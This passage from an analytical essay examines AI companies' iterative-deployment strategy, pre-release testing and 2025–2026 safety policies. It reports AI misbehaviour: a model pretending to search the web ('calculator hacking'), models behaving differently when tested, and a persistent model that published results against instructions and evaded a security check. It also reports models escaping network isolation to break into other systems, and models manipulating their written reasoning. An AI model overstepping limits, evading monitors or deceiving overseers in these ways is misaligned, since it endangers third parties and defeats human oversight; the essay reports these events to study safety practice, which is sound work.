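| Over-optimised summaries | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Hired labellers | No |
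| Excessive caution | Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers and paid workers | No |
| Less creative writing | Leike, Schulman and Wu, 2022 | API customers | Perhaps not, but customers noticed first |
| Flattery | Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers testing unreleased models | No |
| Ways round refusals | Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Paid workers, then the public | Not to show they exist, but to find most of them |
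| Flattery encouraged by users' ratings | OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT's users, and perhaps staff before them | Disputed |

### What a million conversations can reveal

The failures in the table are mostly common ones, which a few dozen people will run into if they look. The argument for release is better when a fault is rare. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

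1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that a fault appears in none of n conversations is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that it appears in any one of them. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, p is 0.00001.

| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

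About 50 people tried ChatGPT before its launch. If each had 100 conversations with it, together they had a 5 per cent chance of seeing this fault. The fault almost certainly appeared if the million people who joined in the first five days had one conversation each.

The formula also applies to conversations that aren't public, and a company can have a computer generate a million test questions. But p depends on what people ask. A fault that appears once in 100,000 real conversations may never appear in a million artificial ones if it arises only from a kind of question that no tester would think of.

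Developers can also estimate the risk of rare failures before one occurs. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a model write questions designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They calculated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, whereas a normal test records only whether the answer was harmful. This let them measure the risk even for questions that the model would almost always refuse. The highest of these probabilities rose steadily with the number of questions, so they could extend the trend from a small test to a large deployment. Their forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 questions, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases involving misuse. But the method works only if the test questions come from the same source as the real ones, and before a release nobody knows exactly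 what people will ask.

### Where the argument from scale fails

In the table's last row, the fault appears ten times on average, so it happens to ten people. If ChatGPT gives ten people a wrong date, OpenAI learns about the fault with little harm done. If it gives ten people working instructions for a weapon, the disaster has already happened by the time OpenAI discovers the fault. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in a day, but it could not take back the advice the model had already given.

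The calculation also assumes that people who meet the fault recognise and report it. If only one in 100 of them does, the chance of at least one report from a million conversations falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. For subtle errors the rate may be even lower, since people usually ask questions because they don't know the answers. Flattery is harder still to detect this way, because the people it affects may press thumbs-up, and more users would then produce more ratings in its favour.

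Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. If it behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, even a million tests that it detects will find no failures. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests.

This is partly an argument for release, because real conversations don't look like tests. In a July 2026 study of its own models, OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts in every group of ordinary tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. But release doesn't solve the problem John Wentworth described, because a model with a reason to hide something could behave well in ordinary chats too.

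### Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

The July 2026 study also offers the best evidence so far on how well a company can predict a model's faults without releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed personal details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had the new, unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using tools. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models.

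OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares its method with an older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble in the past. In the categories where the two could be compared, when a kind of misbehaviour became at least one and a half times more or less common after a release, the new method had predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. The older test was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. According to the paper, OpenAI already uses the older test for launch decisions. By this measure, the test had given the company very little information about which faults would become more common.

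The new method did less well when Williams and colleagues compared it, for GPT-5.4, with simply assuming that every fault would be exactly as common as in the previous model. Overall, their simulation was no more accurate than this assumption, because many faults had hardly changed between the two models. The simulation was more useful where rates did change, giving better predictions in 8 of 11 categories.

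The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed this mainly to differences between the simulation and real use. They suspect the main difference was that they had generated the replies through a separate system from the one ChatGPT used. They have since fixed this.

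Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found it only after release. Williams and colleagues later showed that their method would have caught it beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one fairly common fault, the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. OpenAI says the method can't measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. People would eventually discover such a failure when it happened in real use.

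The method relies on conversations from earlier releases, which makes the learning rationale more exact than it was in 2022. People's use of one model helps a company test the next before anyone else can use it. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from OpenAI's recent private data were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and predictions from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. Although the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and any researcher can download them, predictions from them were within a factor of three for most faults.

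Old conversations are least useful when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, since nobody has yet asked for it. That is also when a company can learn the most from real use and knows least about what the first users might do with the model.

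## Revised accounts and narrower releases, 2025 and 2026

In its March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI traced iterative deployment to its move from a discontinuous to a continuous view of AI progress. A company that expects a sudden jump can learn little from today's systems about the one that will follow the jump, so it can only practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2. On the continuous view, a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

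If progress is gradual, lessons from one system will probably apply to the next, but it doesn't follow that a company must release a system to learn them. It could study the system in private, as Anthropic did in 2022. OpenAI's argument for release therefore also relied on its older claim that laboratory experiments aren't enough. For example, it said it wanted to learn from real use how to make its new reasoning models safe. These models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

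OpenAI also said iterative deployment was meant to give society time to adapt and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands, but it didn't mention revenue.

OpenAI also seems to have edited the passage on GPT-2 within days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which the company had shown "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and "didn't release the model". The current version has "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release". The new description of the caution makes it sound less like an error, and adding "initially" corrects a mistake, since OpenAI published the whole model in November 2019.

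### Brundage's reply and the earlier documents

Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan GPT-2's release, thought most of the statement was good but objected to its account of the history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply. He pointed out that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He said "none of it" had depended on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

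He was more worried that the new history, by treating OpenAI's caution in 2019 as a mistake, would justify ignoring calls for caution now unless they came with overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Otherwise, the rule would be to "just keep shipping". Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be "offering potential future justifications" for departing from its earlier safety standards.

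The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse such as spam, which would be a risk whether AGI arrived gradually or suddenly. It also expected other developers to reproduce the model before long, which fits a belief in gradual progress better than a belief in a sudden jump.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. The company called the decision an experiment, and in November it said it had completed the staged release partly to give other developers a test case. That sounds like a rehearsal for something more dangerous. But a rehearsal is useful whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually, and gradual progress would at least give a company several rehearsals.

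Brundage's "100% consistent" goes too far, though, since the staged release couldn't make a later version of GPT-2 safer.

It is harder to check whether a change of view about AGI led OpenAI to adopt iterative deployment. OpenAI said in June 2020 that releasing its API would help it understand how to deploy future systems. It didn't set out the continuous view until its alignment plan of August 2022, which also warned that sudden jumps would make most of OpenAI's lessons useless. The reason therefore appeared in print two years before the view that supposedly led to it. This isn't conclusive, because expecting to learn about future systems from a present one means assuming that they will have something in common. OpenAI's staff could have held the continuous view in 2020 without writing it down. The documents don't show anyone at OpenAI changing their mind, but they don't rule out a change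 between GPT-2 and the API.

OpenAI's leaders have also given different accounts of how the strategy began. In 2026, Altman said that the worry over GPT-2 led to it, which is closer to Brundage's account.

### Progress in jumps

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, agreed with iterative deployment for the time being but disagreed with most of OpenAI's reasons for it.

He thought OpenAI had drawn the wrong lesson from GPT-2. In 2019 its critics had wanted it to publish the whole model immediately, when nobody knew what the effect would be. The effect turned out to be small, but OpenAI could know that only afterwards. He thought the purpose of iterative deployment was to test such a guess while the company could still turn the model off, and that OpenAI had done this with GPT-2. This is too generous to the staged release, because OpenAI published the weights at each stage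 and couldn't turn off a version once it was out.

Mowshowitz also doubted that progress had been continuous. He thought GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) were each plausible examples of a jump that opened up new uses. But he expected the important jumps to come later, when safety methods that had always worked would stop working. He feared this would happen just as failures became far more dangerous, because the same increase in ability would cause both. He argued that iterative deployment is valuable only if a company uses it partly to find out when to stop.

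Trager also said that learning from each release works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's next systems would differ only slightly from its last.

OpenAI had partly anticipated this, writing that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for future ones. But it didn't say how a company would know when those lessons no longer applied to a new system.

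Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's approach to be "primarily a business case", like every other company's. He thought the safety case happened to support the same decision for now, and called this "essentially a coincidence". If he is right, OpenAI's practice would no longer match its safety reasons once releasing a model became dangerous but stayed profitable. He also thought OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT missed the point. OpenAI had said that whether people saw the launch as a setback or a learning opportunity depended on whether they expected progress to be sudden or gradual. In his view, the launch mainly set off a rush of investment in AI and turned OpenAI into a product company, and these effects matter just as much if progress is gradual.

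He suggested distinguishing open from closed iterative deployment. He wrote that a company can move much faster with closed deployment and still be responsible, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

OpenAI had allowed for something like this in its 2025 statement. It wrote that the risks of some future model might be unacceptable even given its benefits. OpenAI might then test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself. For instance, a company with a model that is very good at finding security flaws could publish fixes for them without releasing the model.

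### Learning from staff

Sixteen months later OpenAI reported on a closed deployment and called it a success for iterative deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and they ran into failures that OpenAI's tests had missed.

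The failures came from the model's persistence. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only within the company. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem and evaded a security check that got in its way.

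OpenAI's controls had mostly judged one action at a time. This works badly for a model that acts for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable even when no user would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI stopped staff from using the model and made four changes. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, added a monitor that follows the model's work throughout and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

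This is better evidence of learning than OpenAI offered in 2022. The company described specific failures, changed both the model and the rules for using it, and checked whether the changes had helped. But it gave no figures for how much more misbehaviour the safeguards caught, and it acknowledged that the model might not misbehave the same way each time. Several weeks without incident among a limited number of users can't rule out a rare failure either.

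OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The case supports that conclusion, since staff had real work to give the model, unlike most of the paid workers who tested Anthropic's assistant in 2022.

It doesn't show that the public had to be involved, because no customer found any of these failures. OpenAI widened access to one model in steps, looking for harm between steps and retraining the model along the way. Apart from the retraining, this is closer to staged release than to releasing one system after another. Anthropic had done something similar in 2022, when it gave paid workers a new assistant every week, and had treated this as part of training.

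OpenAI's employees also don't fully represent the public. They are mostly technical people with similar jobs, and few of them have a reason to use a model for fraud. Their use of ChatGPT probably wouldn't have shown OpenAI how many people ask it for deeply personal advice.

### Danger before release

The learning rationale treats the laboratory as a safe place that can't teach a company everything, but a security incident at OpenAI showed that the laboratory isn't reliably safe. OpenAI began responding to the incident on 5 July 2026, 15 days before it published its report on the persistent model. The incident had started during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no plans to release the model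 mainly responsible. These details come from a report that OpenAI published in August, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article.

This would have happened even if OpenAI had never released another product. It therefore weakens the idea that keeping a model private avoids its risks, and that private testing is a cautious alternative to release. Until then, OpenAI hadn't monitored every training run and test in which its models used tools. It had concentrated on staff use and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous.

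On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in another unreleased model, Astra, which had not been involved in the July incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

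Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved. It would now require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. Monitoring was using about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

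Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the model, requires safeguards before release for a model with high capability, but requires them during development for one with critical capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". A written rule followed by a costly delay is much better evidence of a safety motive than a launch post, though OpenAI also had an obvious interest in not breaking into another company again.

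On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to be rated critical, the top rating in the framework. The rating didn't keep Astra private, but it led to stronger safeguards for the model's release, which *Path to Astra* sets out.

### A review before each step

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges these measures into a sequence. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or not release the model, according to 日本時事新聞.

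| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and investigations afterwards |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. It described letting staff use a model as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests how it behaves on records of earlier programming work, much as its researchers had replayed old ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI then considers what staff see when deciding whether to release the model.

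By then the isolation had failed again, on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in it and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August it had said it expected staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

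Releases have also become narrower. OpenAI limits some of its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to experts it has vetted, a step it said in 2025 that it might take. Its most capable models also go to outside testers before release. Two days before it described the three stages, OpenAI announced that it was placing evaluators from four organisations inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These evaluators can see more than OpenAI's research partners on GPT-2 could, but OpenAI still decides whether a model moves to the next stage.

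### Anthropic's speed limit

Anthropic loosened its rules before it called for stricter ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company weakened the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, and that by August it was working on new tests for hacking ability.

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development at the frontier.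 Amodei still considered a general halt infeasible and undesirable.

The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a developer can use a new model to help build the next. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. The wait restricts a company's use of its own model, whereas older arguments about learning from deployment concerned customers. A model that helps design its successor can pass on a fault before any customer has seen either model.

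A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. If a company produces a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait makes its best model unavailable for about 12 per cent of the time it could spend helping to build the next one. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the figure would be 47 per cent. A 90-day wait on that shorter cycle would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor, though people and older models could carry on working.

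Whether 14 days is long enough depends on the problem. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend, but took about nine months to act on what AI Dungeon's players were writing. A company that is looking hard will act faster than that, but in 14 days it could easily miss a problem that appears only on tasks lasting weeks.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treats this as the essay's main news. Such a delay involves a sacrifice that words alone do not, although Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Investors may have had several reasons to buy, but the rise makes it harder to see the delay as purely a sacrifice.

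Amodei argued that careful companies improve the whole industry by example, because job applicants and customers press rival companies to copy them. He admitted that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He had given this concern about acceleration as his reason for withholding Claude in 2022. He didn't mention learning from users in either point. He argued for going slower because safety work takes time, regardless of who does it or where the evidence comes from.

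### The old reasoning or its limits

OpenAI can reasonably say that it was applying its original argument more carefully. It had opened its API to selected users first, and the staged reviews of 2026 follow the same pattern. On this reading, ChatGPT's sudden launch to everyone was the exception, and the company has returned to its earlier practice with a far more capable model.

The July report also confirms the argument's factual premise that people using a model for real work will find faults that tests miss, so it would be odd to count that as a retreat. If OpenAI had relied on its tests alone, it would have given the persistent model to more people before discovering how it behaved.

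It can be argued that OpenAI has conceded something, because it used to justify public release by the need to learn from use. Hardly anyone had denied that a company learns by using its own models; the dispute was over releasing them to the public. In 2026 OpenAI found serious faults without public release, and found them in time to fix them because the public wasn't using the models. This success supports learning from use, but it also makes public release look less necessary as the first way to do it.

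This arrangement also doesn't help society adjust. A school or a government can't get used to a model that only OpenAI's staff have seen, and during each extra month of private use, only the company adjusts. OpenAI may be right to accept that delay when a model can break into other people's computers, but it is then choosing between two purposes that it had long presented as compatible.

Lessons from one model also do not always carry over to the next. The long-running model surprised OpenAI by responding to obstacles differently from its predecessors, so tests designed around those earlier models missed the problem. The jump between models was small, and OpenAI coped with it. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why rigorous safety arguments are hard to make for AI.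 OpenAI wants such arguments, based on evidence about the particular model, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would need them less if it could rely on lessons from the previous system.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes nearest to an open concession. He expects capability jumps in the next few years at least as large as those of the last three. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI has since said it will advocate international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Its 2023 promise to change course named no thresholds, but the company now has some and has acted on one.

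Pachocki still believed in learning by experiment, though. He described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and he thought checking whether alignment methods work was arguably more important than the methods themselves. The experiments now happen at an earlier stage, where OpenAI tries to contain a failure before it reaches customers.

On balance, the 2026 rules keep the claim that some things can't be learned from tests, only from use, but drop the assumption that the public should be among the first users of every new system. The old argument still holds for an ordinary chatbot fault, such as pretending to search the web, since OpenAI found that fault after release and nobody was badly hurt. For a model that can attack other companies' systems, OpenAI now asks for evidence of safety before its own employees can use it freely.

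Pachocki also reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on its main way of checking for hidden misbehaviour, which is to read a model's chain of thought. Smaller releases don't solve this problem. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the chain of thought in training, so that the model has no direct reason to disguise it. But newer models do more without writing out their reasoning, and they are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Staff caught the persistent model partly because it wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get round a security check.
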